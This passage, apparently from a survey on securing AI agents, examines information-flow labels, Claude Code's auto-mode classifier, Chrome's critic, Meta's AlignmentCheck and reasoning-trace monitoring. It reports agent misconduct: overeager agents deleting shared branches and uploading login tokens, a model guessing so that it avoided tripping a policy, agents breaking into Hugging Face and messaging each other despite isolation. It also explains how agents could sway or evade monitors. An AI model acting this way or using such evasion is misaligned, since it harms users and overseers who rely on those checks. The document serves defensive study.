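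SPA is stricter than Fides about the isolated model's answers. A value that comes from an untrusted email stays untrusted whatever its format, and one untrusted argument is enough to reject a call. The payment of 42000 cents to the account on file would therefore fail if the payment tool required trusted inputs. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument as a possible improvement.

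### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels only get stricter as an agent reads more, so an office agent that opens an outside email could be unable to pay, send or delete anything for the rest of the session without asking someone. Engineers call this label creep, and it is the main practical objection to taint tracking for agents.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far a better arrangement of agents could reduce it. Their simulation ran no actual model. It generated random tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls, and divided the calls among several agents that remember whatever reaches them. Some calls introduced a restrictive label, which then spread to every agent that received the data. The measure of damage was

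utility loss = tool calls that introduce or run under the restrictive label ÷ all tool calls

The loss was smallest when agents could message each other directly. With five working agents and four labelled calls, sending messages through a central orchestrator added about 5 percentage points to the loss, because the orchestrator picked up every agent's labels and passed them on. Across nine arrangements, the loss had a rank correlation of up to −0.96 with the share of possible direct links that existed. Spreading the work over more agents also reduced the loss, but each link is another channel to monitor. If every agent can message every other, five agents have 10 links and twenty have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped too. In the invoice example, one agent would handle the inbox and another would handle payments.

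No arrangement eliminated the problem, because a payment agent still needs the amount from the email. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to relax labels safely. Other researchers have tried to make labels more precise or to help an agent continue after it is blocked.

A system can use finer labels by labeling each field of an email separately. If the mail server can authenticate the sender's address and add a reliable date, those fields can be T while the subject and body are U. The agent could then find the supplier's latest email without reading any text that the supplier wrote. Fides already labels fields separately, so the losses in the table above occur even with field-level labels.

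**Labels based on influence.** If the email had no effect on the agent's answer, the answer doesn't need to carry the email's label. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) that looks for a smaller set of messages that produces much the same response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. *GIF* (2026) measures influence inside the model by slightly changing a passage's numerical representation and observing how much the model's output probabilities change. If they barely change, little information has flowed from the passage, and the system may not need to intervene.

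Such methods could lift restrictions on an agent that has opened a newsletter and is now answering a question about holidays. But it is hard to choose how much influence is too much, because an email that changes only the account number leaves nearly all of the agent's response the same. Reading the reasoning trace doesn't settle this either, since Gema and colleagues found that models often leave out the influence of tool results.

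NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ghost in the Agent*, works after the run is over. It reads the log of tool calls, stored memories and reasoning traces, and tries to link each sensitive action to an untrusted source. It first looks for copied text, then for text with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it has a model compare the agent's history with a version in which the suspect text is replaced by something neutral, and judge whether the agent would still have acted as it did. This can catch an email that led the agent to use a different tool, even if none of the email's words appear in the call. NeuroTaint uses the trace as evidence but gives it no authority, which fits the weak form of the stance.

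Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from a source to a sensitive action:

| | Real flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| Fides | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real flows found, and 1 is perfect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fides, which is designed to block risky paths whether or not anything harmful travelled along them, so many of its false alarms are by design. Cai and colleagues also built this benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. On two older benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, the systems scored about the same. An investigator can tolerate missing 13 flows in 200, but if a check on the payment tool missed that many, an attacker could keep sending emails until one got through.

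A system can also keep its labels strict but let the agent recover when a policy blocks an action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends Fides into a system called Prudentia. Its model can see the labels and policies and plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes the label from U (untrusted) to T (trusted). If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

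Kolluri and colleagues also question the comparison behind the objection. Without labels, an agent has no way to identify safe actions, so many products require the user to approve every consequential action. They counted how many approvals each design would need across the tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48, the same agent with labels 32, and Fides 19. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 against 37 for Fides, and completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. By this measure, labels save people work, but the researchers assumed that users would approve the right things, and endorsement makes a careless approval more harmful. For example, an employee who endorses a supplier's email because the invoice looks normal also endorses the new account number in it.

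APPA, by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, makes approvals narrower. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent which remedies the company has set up in advance:

- completing a missing step, such as a check that has to come before a payment
- getting approval for this exact call from a person, a rule or another model
- running the data through an approved transformation, such as one that removes personal details
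- reading the risky material in a temporary copy of the conversation

Approval covers one call with the arguments the approver saw, and doesn't change the labels. Someone in accounts could approve a $420 payment to the new account without making the rest of the email trusted or authorising next month's payment. The temporary copy works much like the isolated model. It starts with the same context and labels, reads the email, and returns only values in a fixed format. The system can then discard the copy. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that the copy may still return a false value in the right format, so a company has to decide explicitly whether to trust it.

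No attacks succeeded against APPA in 1,320 test runs with three models, and it completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and test. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of a set of simulated company tasks. This fell to 35% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without the temporary copies, though still no attacks succeeded. Many of the completed tasks therefore depended on these recovery steps. Attacks did succeed against the two versions of Fides in the comparison, but Kravchenko and colleagues had configured them without several of the rules that the company tasks test, such as the order in which steps must happen. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Fides could perform at its best.

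### What a clean label doesn't cover

The misread record and the evaded hold from earlier both pass with a T label, because no untrusted source influenced either payment.

Fides isn't meant to catch these. Costa and colleagues treat the model as trusted and note that it can make mistakes even when all its data is trusted. Kolluri and colleagues accordingly say that label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but can't replace it in general.

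In one Fides test, a model's guess got past the policy check. The task was to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. Fides had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The model could have opened them, but that would have tainted the context and blocked the password change. Instead it saw one large amount, decided that it was suspicious and changed the password. The guess was right, so the benchmark counted the task as complete. The policy allowed the change because the model had not read the descriptions, and it would have allowed the change even if the guess had been wrong.

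APPA goes a little further by treating the model as untrusted and basing some of its rules on what has already happened instead of on labels. For example, a company could require a recorded release from the accounts department before any payment to a supplier on hold. This rule would stop the agent from paying the supplier before that release, whatever its reason. The agent could still pay another firm with a similar name, so the payment tool also needs to compare the payee with the request.

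A clean label can also be wrong. The labels are part of the trusted computing base, and the invoice arrangement depends on the supplier list being correctly labeled T. If suppliers can change their bank details through a web form, a thief who gets into a supplier's account can put a new number on the list. That number will also be labeled T, so the agent will send the payment to it.

### Secrets in the trace

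Confidentiality labels apply to reasoning too. By the propagation rule, only someone who may read everything the agent has read may read its trace.

This matters because a model's reasoning often contains personal information even when its final answer leaves it out, as Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*. Suppose the supplier is a self-employed electrician whose record includes a home address. The agent may copy the address into its reasoning while checking that it has the right person, then tell the employee only that it has paid $420. A filter that checks only the answer would miss the address in the reasoning.

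But people other than the employee may see the trace. The possible attackers in *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) include anyone who later gains access to stored traces or logs, including through monitoring and debugging tools. Fides doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that attackers can't see what the model writes and checks policies only at tool calls. Saving a trace to a log isn't normally a tool call. A company that wants labels to protect its logs has to treat the log as a sink and check who can read it.

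Searching traces for private details will find only some of them. *Safer Reasoning Traces* counts a leak when a marked detail from the prompt reappears in the text, but doesn't count paraphrases. Such a test would miss "the electrician who lives above the bakery", as well as the subtler influence on word choice that *Can You Keep a Secret?* measured.

Das and colleagues substantially reduced the leaks, with little loss of performance, by getting models to reason without the private details. Instructions worked best on the strongest models, while weaker ones needed extra training. But a model that learns to keep chosen details out of its reasoning is also learning to control its trace, and OpenAI treats such control as a sign that a model may be harder to monitor.

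Restricting access to the log avoids that risk, but strict labels can shut out the people who are supposed to review it. If the agent reads a file open only to the employee and the accounts department, and a memo open only to the employee and the finance director, only the employee may read the trace. A security reviewer could read it only if someone with the authority to relax the label did so.

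## What happens when the check on an action cannot see the reasoning?

Labels show where data came from, but not whether a user wanted a particular action. If an engineer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", no label shows whether that includes versions of the code that colleagues share. Many products ask the user to decide. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code accepted 93% of these requests, and people who get many of them tend to stop reading what they approve. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place without seeing the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design, the alternatives the company tried and the error rates.

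### Four causes and two layers

Anthropic designed auto mode for four causes of dangerous actions:

- Overeagerness, in which the agent pursues the user's real goal but takes steps the user wouldn't approve, such as using a password it happened to find
- Honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy
- Prompt injection
- Misalignment, which Anthropic said it did not see in practice at the time

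Overeagerness is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and looks like ordinary problem-solving. Anthropic had also seen it happen. One agent had deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, another had uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third had tried to restructure a live database. The company therefore tuned the check to catch overeagerness and mistakes. But the check doesn't need to identify the cause, because blocking the action works against all four.

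In the first layer of auto mode, a detector scans files, web pages and other tool results for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the agent's context and still passes the result on. In the second layer, a model that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier checks each action before it runs. To succeed, an injection has to mislead the agent despite any warning and then produce an action that the classifier rates as safe and in line with the user's request.

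Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows the agent to read and search files, and to edit files inside the project's folder, where the user can review the changes later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to the classifier. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions users have granted, such as running any Python script, because the most damaging commands would otherwise skip the check.

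The classifier works in two stages. Stage 1 outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, stage 2 reviews the same material, writes out its own reasoning and makes the final decision. After a block, the agent can look for a safer route, but the system escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

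### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages and the executable part of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, the descriptions the agent attaches to its calls, and the tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent could use it to lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It removes the tool results because an attacker's text enters through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it doesn't need the file to judge the action, because the user never asked the agent to send passwords to an outside address.

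A check that cannot see the reasoning applies the strong form of the stance, but only to the agent's actions. It can't treat the agent's words as permission or as a warning sign. According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's product documentation, if a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction in a later message. The agent's own judgement that the review has finished doesn't lift it.

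According to the documentation, the classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file where a team keeps standing instructions for the agent. An instruction there affects both the agent and the classifier that checks it, so a company has to control who can edit the file. This description covers the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the review instead, and they may not have the same limits on what they read.

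Removing the agent's prose still leaves some of its writing in view, because the agent also writes the tool calls. It can put "approved by the user" in a script comment or "approved by finance" in a payment reference. Anthropic tells the classifier to judge an action by its real effect rather than its surface wording. That should reduce the influence of such remarks, but the classifier can still see them.

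Anthropic also tried other designs on its test set of overeager actions. Performance got worse when the classifier was given the agent's messages and the tool results. The company suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less room to influence the decision. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for because its input didn't include their requests.

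The comparison supports Anthropic's choice but doesn't show how much harm the reasoning did by itself. Anthropic added messages and tool results at the same time, so either could have caused the drop, and it gave no figures for the alternatives. The Claude incidents are better evidence that reasoning can persuade a monitor, since the monitor there flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning. But those records came from one model, and reasoning in ordinary work may be much less misleading.

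### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It used the first, 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents, to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless work. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, and the third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic) |
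|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 sees only what stage 1 has flagged, so it can correct a false alarm but can't recover a dangerous action that stage 1 let through. If stage 1 misses a share *m* of the dangerous actions, and stage 2 releases a share *c* of those that stage 1 caught, then

total missed = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

For the overeager actions, 0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934 × *c*, so *c* is about 11%. This means stage 2 releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that stage 1 caught. But it also releases about 95% of the harmless actions that stage 1 flags, which cuts the number blocked from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions.

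The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use and also the least certain. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all approvals, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

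Later tests dealt with deliberate attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the check had almost nothing to stop. The effect of a check was easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the model had full access and in 5.83% under the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex.

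### Looked-up facts and misjudged consent

A check that can't see tool results can't tell a looked-up fact from an invented one. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent proposes to delete job abc123. The agent may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs, guessed it from a similar name, or made it up. The classifier checking the action sees the same command in all three cases. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic accepts that the classifier can't tell where the ID came from in return for better protection against injection.

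The classifier can miss ordinary facts, such as whether a code repository is public. The agent can run a command to find out, but Anthropic says the command's output doesn't reach the classifier in requests from Claude Code. The classifier does see a user's message saying that the repository is public.

A system can fill some of these gaps without relying on the agent's account. When the agent issues a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for such work itself and gives the classifier the result. Anthropic added this and similar information, such as whether a repository is public, after the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Across Apollo's attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but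 missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The added information comes from software outside the model, so the agent can't slant it in its own favour.

Most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined had a different cause. The classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent then tries a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, and the classifier treats the request as consent. Sometimes the classifier also took approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

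Seeing the agent's reasoning would probably not have prevented these mistakes. The evidence about consent was in the user's messages, which the classifier could already read, and the agent would have argued for its own interpretation in its reasoning. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

Under the current documentation, a user can clear a block only by naming both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch. By the same standard, "pay this month's invoice" is consent to a payment but not to a new bank account. An approval normally covers one action, so the next one needs its own. No approval in the conversation can override certain rules, including the built-in rule against sending private data outside.

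### Handoffs between agents

Consent is even easier to misread when one agent gives work to another. Claude Code can hand parts of a task to subagents, and inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message normally would. A classifier that checked only the subagent's record would treat every task as one the user had requested.

Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the work. At that point, the classifier still has the user's actual request and can identify the instruction as the agent's own choice. If the task looks dangerous, the subagent never starts. If it does start, each of its actions goes through the same checks as the main agent's.

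When the subagent finishes, the classifier runs again and reviews everything the subagent did, because a harmless task may have led it to a web page with planted instructions. According to the documentation, the classifier also reviews the final report before the main agent reads it. If it finds a problem, it still delivers the report but adds a security warning at the top. Unlike the first check, which can prevent harm, this one relies on the main agent to heed the warning. Any dangerous action the main agent then proposes still has to pass the classifier.

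At these points the check does read text that an agent wrote, because delegated tasks and reports consist of such text. It treats both as potentially dangerous. Newer versions also review each message between agents before delivering it, although the default rules allow messages between agents in the same session.

If one office agent reads the invoices and another pays them, the payment agent may see only an order to pay $420 to an account "which the employee has approved". A check at the handoff can compare that order with the employee's actual words and find no mention of an account.

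### People as the check

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It argued, in part, that people were a weaker check than they seemed. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the longer plans Claude asked them to approve.

To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode:

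| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would hardly have helped, since the testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed. The testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

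The study shows convincingly that people who approve commands all day will miss most dangerous ones. It is weaker evidence about what a careful reviewer could do. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the study avoided the questions of consent that the classifier handles worst. It doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier raised false alarms, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

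Anthropic also found a difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

The tester study didn't vary the agent's explanations, so it can't show whether better ones would have helped. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to flawed reasoning about moral judgements. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction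 or inserted an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error and whether they would trust the model to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust in the system averaged 3.12 among people who missed a flaw, almost as high as among those who had read sound reasoning. It averaged 1.99 among those who reported an error in flawed reasoning. This doesn't prove that noticing the error lowered their trust, because people who already disliked the verdict may have looked harder for faults.

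Park and colleagues also randomly varied the tone of the reasoning. When it used words such as "might" and "perhaps", 50.4% of participants reported an error, compared with 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "obviously". The confident wording seems to have made people less critical, but their trust in the system hardly changed, so asking how much they trusted it would not have revealed the effect.

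Models had the same weakness as people. Six of them caught 30% to 68% of the missing steps, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. When Park and colleagues asked a model specifically about missing steps, it caught 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

Moral judgements about pictures differ greatly from payments, where a reviewer can often look up the right answer. Some participants may also have thought a missing step too obvious to mention. But missing information is a serious problem for an invoice agent, since Gema and colleagues found that traces are especially likely to leave out the influence of tool results. If the agent explains that the amount and order number match but doesn't mention that the account number came from an email, the explanation has the kind of flaw that both people and models are worst at noticing. A confirmation box would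 be more useful if the payment program filled it in with "This account is not on file for this supplier."

### Checks in Chrome and LlamaFirewall

Google also withholds much of the context from its check on agents in the Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate Gemini model, called the User Alignment Critic, that examines each action the main model proposes. The critic receives data about the action but no unfiltered web content, and checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If it rejects the action, it sends the reason to the main model, which can then plan again. After repeated failures, the main model can return control to the user.

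Parker's post justifies the restriction as protection against prompt injection and doesn't discuss whether the agent's own reasoning might persuade the critic. The effect is similar to auto mode's. Parker accepts that the critic has less context but argues that its job is also simpler, since it only approves or rejects actions. Text on a web page can't reach the critic directly, but a page that has misled the main model can still influence the action the critic reviews.

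Besides the critic, Chrome has other software that limits the agent to websites relevant to the task, and the agent must ask before opening sensitive sites on a fixed list, including banking sites. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) says that Chrome also requires a person's approval before the agent submits a financial transaction. Google shows users a log of the agent's steps and logic, so they may read an account that could persuade them, while the critic doesn't. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives error rates for the critic, so it can't be compared with auto mode.

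Meta chose the opposite design for AlignmentCheck, which reads the agent's reasoning. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, a language model compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's objective and looks for signs that someone has hijacked the agent. This is meant to catch injections that seem harmless when a filter examines them one at a time. AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safeguards. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as in production use at Meta but calls AlignmentCheck "still experimental".

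In a sample run in Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial*, an agent books an appointment and sends a confirmation as the user asked, then tries to attach a malicious file to the email. AlignmentCheck flags the attachment as unrelated to the task and refers the case to a person. The action alone would have raised suspicion here. Reading the reasoning should matter more when an action looks normal but the agent has recorded a bad reason for it.

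AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in a private Meta dataset and raised false alarms in 2.5% of harmless cases, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the LlamaFirewall paper. In a separate test on AgentDojo, the complete LlamaFirewall reduced successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.7%, but that figure includes the effect of a filter on incoming text. The 83% can't be compared with auto mode's results, because the attacks, the agents and the models behind the checks all differed.

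Because AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning trace, it can see how a suspicious instruction from a web page affected the agent's plan, which auto mode's classifier can't do. But it is also exposed to everything auto mode keeps out, including a confident explanation of why the action is fine. Its value also depends on getting the real trace, because a company whose provider shows only a summary of the reasoning would be auditing that summary instead.

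### The three checks on the invoice

The dishonest email, the misread record and the evaded hold all end in the same tool call, a $420 payment to the firm with the similar name.

A classifier like auto mode's would see the employee's request and the payment, so it would have no basis for treating the three cases differently. The employee never named an account, and the classifier can't see the lookup that would show who owns the account being paid. If it treats the account number as the agent's own unauthorised choice, it will also block correct payments, because the agent has to look up the right number too. If it allows such numbers, it may allow all three wrong payments.

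The payment program could solve this the way Claude Code handles unsaved work, by looking up the account and adding to the classifier's input that it belongs to a different firm. A fixed rule could then block the payment without any model. The classifier would still be useful for questions a rule handles badly, such as whether the employee's reply "fine, use the new details" refers to this supplier's bank account or a delivery address.

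Chrome's critic would probably approve the payment if the data it receives shows the expected amount and a familiar-looking name, since the employee asked to pay an invoice. Chrome would then ask the employee to approve the transaction. This request might get more attention than the tester study suggests, because it comes once, at an important moment, rather than 50 times in an afternoon. Still, the employee can spot the error only if the request shows who owns the account, or if they check for themselves.

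AlignmentCheck would have more evidence, and its verdict could differ between the three versions. In the attack, it could detect that the new account number came from the email and that the employee never approved it, or it could accept the agent's statement that the supplier had changed banks. The misread record would be hard to catch, because the agent writes that the account is on file and appears to be doing what the employee wanted. An auditor looking for signs of hijacking has little reason to compare account numbers row by row. With the evaded hold, the agent might write "supplier on hold, other account approved", which should be enough to send the payment to a person. If the agent writes only "approved", AlignmentCheck would have to find the hold in the tool results, despite reasoning that suggests there is no problem to look for.

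## What does oversight lose if the reasoning is ignored?

If the invoice agent bypasses a hold and writes "supplier on hold, other account approved" in its reasoning, a classifier like auto mode's doesn't receive that remark. It may still block the payment for another reason. If it doesn't, the company will have discarded what may have been its only warning before the payment went out.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists four places where an overseer can look for problems: a model's internal activations, its reasoning trace, its actions in the outside world and its messages to other agents. Most companies that buy access to a model can't see its activations, and an agent working alone sends no messages. If these companies also ignore the trace, they can check only the agent's actions, which don't show how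 it reasoned. The experts disagreed about whether watching and restricting actions will be enough to prevent harm.

### Why a trace might reveal intent

Korbak and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a trace might reveal misbehaviour. A model may need the trace as a scratchpad for a hard task, or it may write out its reasoning from habit on an easier one. Monitoring is more reliable when the model needs the trace, because training can change a habit but the model can't drop a step it depends on. They say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from each. Paying the wrong firm takes no difficult reasoning, so the invoice company would depend mostly on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning.

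Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and leave the trace mostly ungraded, so the model learns to keep objectionable things out of its answers but has less reason to keep them out of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues give examples of such reasoning, including "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The second is almost exactly what the invoice company would want to know about an attack, and the company could not learn it from the payment itself.

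A trace can also give earlier warning. Suppose an agent plans to invent a supplier, get it approved and pay it in ten tool calls. The first few calls look like ordinary office work, so a monitor that sees only actions can't detect the fraud until a pattern emerges. If the agent writes its plan in the trace first, a monitor that reads the trace can raise the alarm before the first call.

### Detection with and without the reasoning

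OpenAI defines monitorability as how well an overseer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The definition doesn't specify what the overseer reads, so researchers can give monitors different material and compare how much they catch. Korbak and colleagues cite two earlier studies as reason to think that monitors that read a model's reasoning can catch more than monitors that see only its actions.

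*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the traces and final answers of open-weight models that received misleading hints. A monitor reading only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint's influence, and more than 90% for two of the models. The answer alone acknowledged the hint in only 0.5% of cases, and neither text did in 11.8%. An office agent's final answer is the message telling the employee that it has paid the invoice, and a company that kept only those messages would lose much of what the traces contain.

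Detection also depends on whether the influence is explicit or implicit. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares the same influence in both forms. The implicit form still changed the models' behaviour, but the monitor's detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower than for the explicit form in two of the four settings, and 11 points lower in a third. Most earlier tests used explicit influence, so they may overstate how well monitoring works in ordinary use. An email telling the model to "use this account" is explicit influence. If the finance director instead spends a month praising people who pay early in emails the model reads, the influence is implicit, and the trace may well omit its effect.

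Oversight that ignores a model's reasoning could miss early warnings of harmful behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's current reasoning monitor wasn't running at the time, but according to the company's incident report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in.

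OpenAI made this claim with hindsight and has an interest in its being believed. The quoted statement gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't compare the monitor with one that reads only actions. The agents were sending each other thousands of messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and a monitor of network activity might also have detected this.

Staging misbehaviour to test a monitor on every kind of task would take a lot of work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier substitute, in which a language model grades traces for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A falling score would be a useful warning, but a high score is less informative because a trace can justify a payment clearly and completely without mentioning the email that prompted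 it.

### The one-sided rule

Evidence this uneven can support a one-way rule, under which an overseer may treat an action as more suspicious because the trace is incriminating, but may not clear it because the trace looks innocent.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments and 100 of them, or 1%, are bad. A monitor reads every trace. It flags a share *r* of the bad payments, because their traces reveal the problem, and it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Writing *p* for the share of payments that are bad and *f* for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

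P(bad | flag) = *pr* ÷ [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

P(bad | clean trace) = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The results depend heavily on how much the traces reveal:

| | Traces reveal 60% of bad payments | Traces reveal 5% of bad payments |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments flagged | 60 | 5 |
| Harmless payments flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged payment is bad | 38% | 5% |
| Bad payments with a clean trace | 40 | 95 |
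| Chance that a payment with a clean trace is bad | 0.4% | 0.96% |

With the more revealing traces, a flag raises the probability that a payment is bad from 1% to 38%, which easily justifies a phone call to the supplier. A clean trace more than halves the risk, to 0.4%, but 40 bad payments still have clean traces. With the less revealing traces, a clean trace barely changes the risk.

A company rarely knows how much its model's reasoning traces reveal. If they reveal little, acting on flags wastes some time on harmless payments, but relaxing other checks because a trace is clean lets bad payments through.

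The difference is larger when the monitor works alongside an action check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the check misses 20% of bad payments, and that traces are equally revealing whether or not the check catches the payment:

| Rule | Bad payments missed if traces reveal 60% | Bad payments missed if traces reveal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The check decides alone | 20% | 20% |
| A flag can also stop a payment that the check allows | 8% | 19% |
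| A clean trace can release a payment that the check blocks | 52% | 96% |

The second row is the one-sided rule. The exact figures depend on the assumption about traces, which is probably too generous, because a bad payment that the check misses may also have an unremarkable trace. But under this rule the company can never miss more than the 20% that the check misses alone, because a flag can only stop more payments. If clean traces could release payments that the check had stopped, the company would miss at least 20%.

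The calculation assumes that the company knows its rates and that they stay the same from case to case. An attacker or a misaligned model could target the cases where traces reveal least, so an average measured on ordinary mistakes may not apply. The 1% starting figure is also high for a real office. If only 1 payment in 1,000 were bad, a payment flagged by the better monitor would have about a 6% chance of being bad. That may still be acceptable if following up takes little effort. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that monitors with many false alarms are useful when the model can try the action again.

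The rule has drawbacks. Anyone who can get alarming words into a trace can delay payments or overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. If the company has only a few reviewers, sending them flagged payments first leaves less attention for payments with clean traces, so a clean trace still leads to some leniency. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged payments limits this and helps estimate how many bad payments the traces fail to reveal.

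### Reading a trace as data

AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use models as monitors, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Such a monitor can read a trace much as the isolated model in Fides reads an email, with no tools, a fixed answer format and no power to approve anything.

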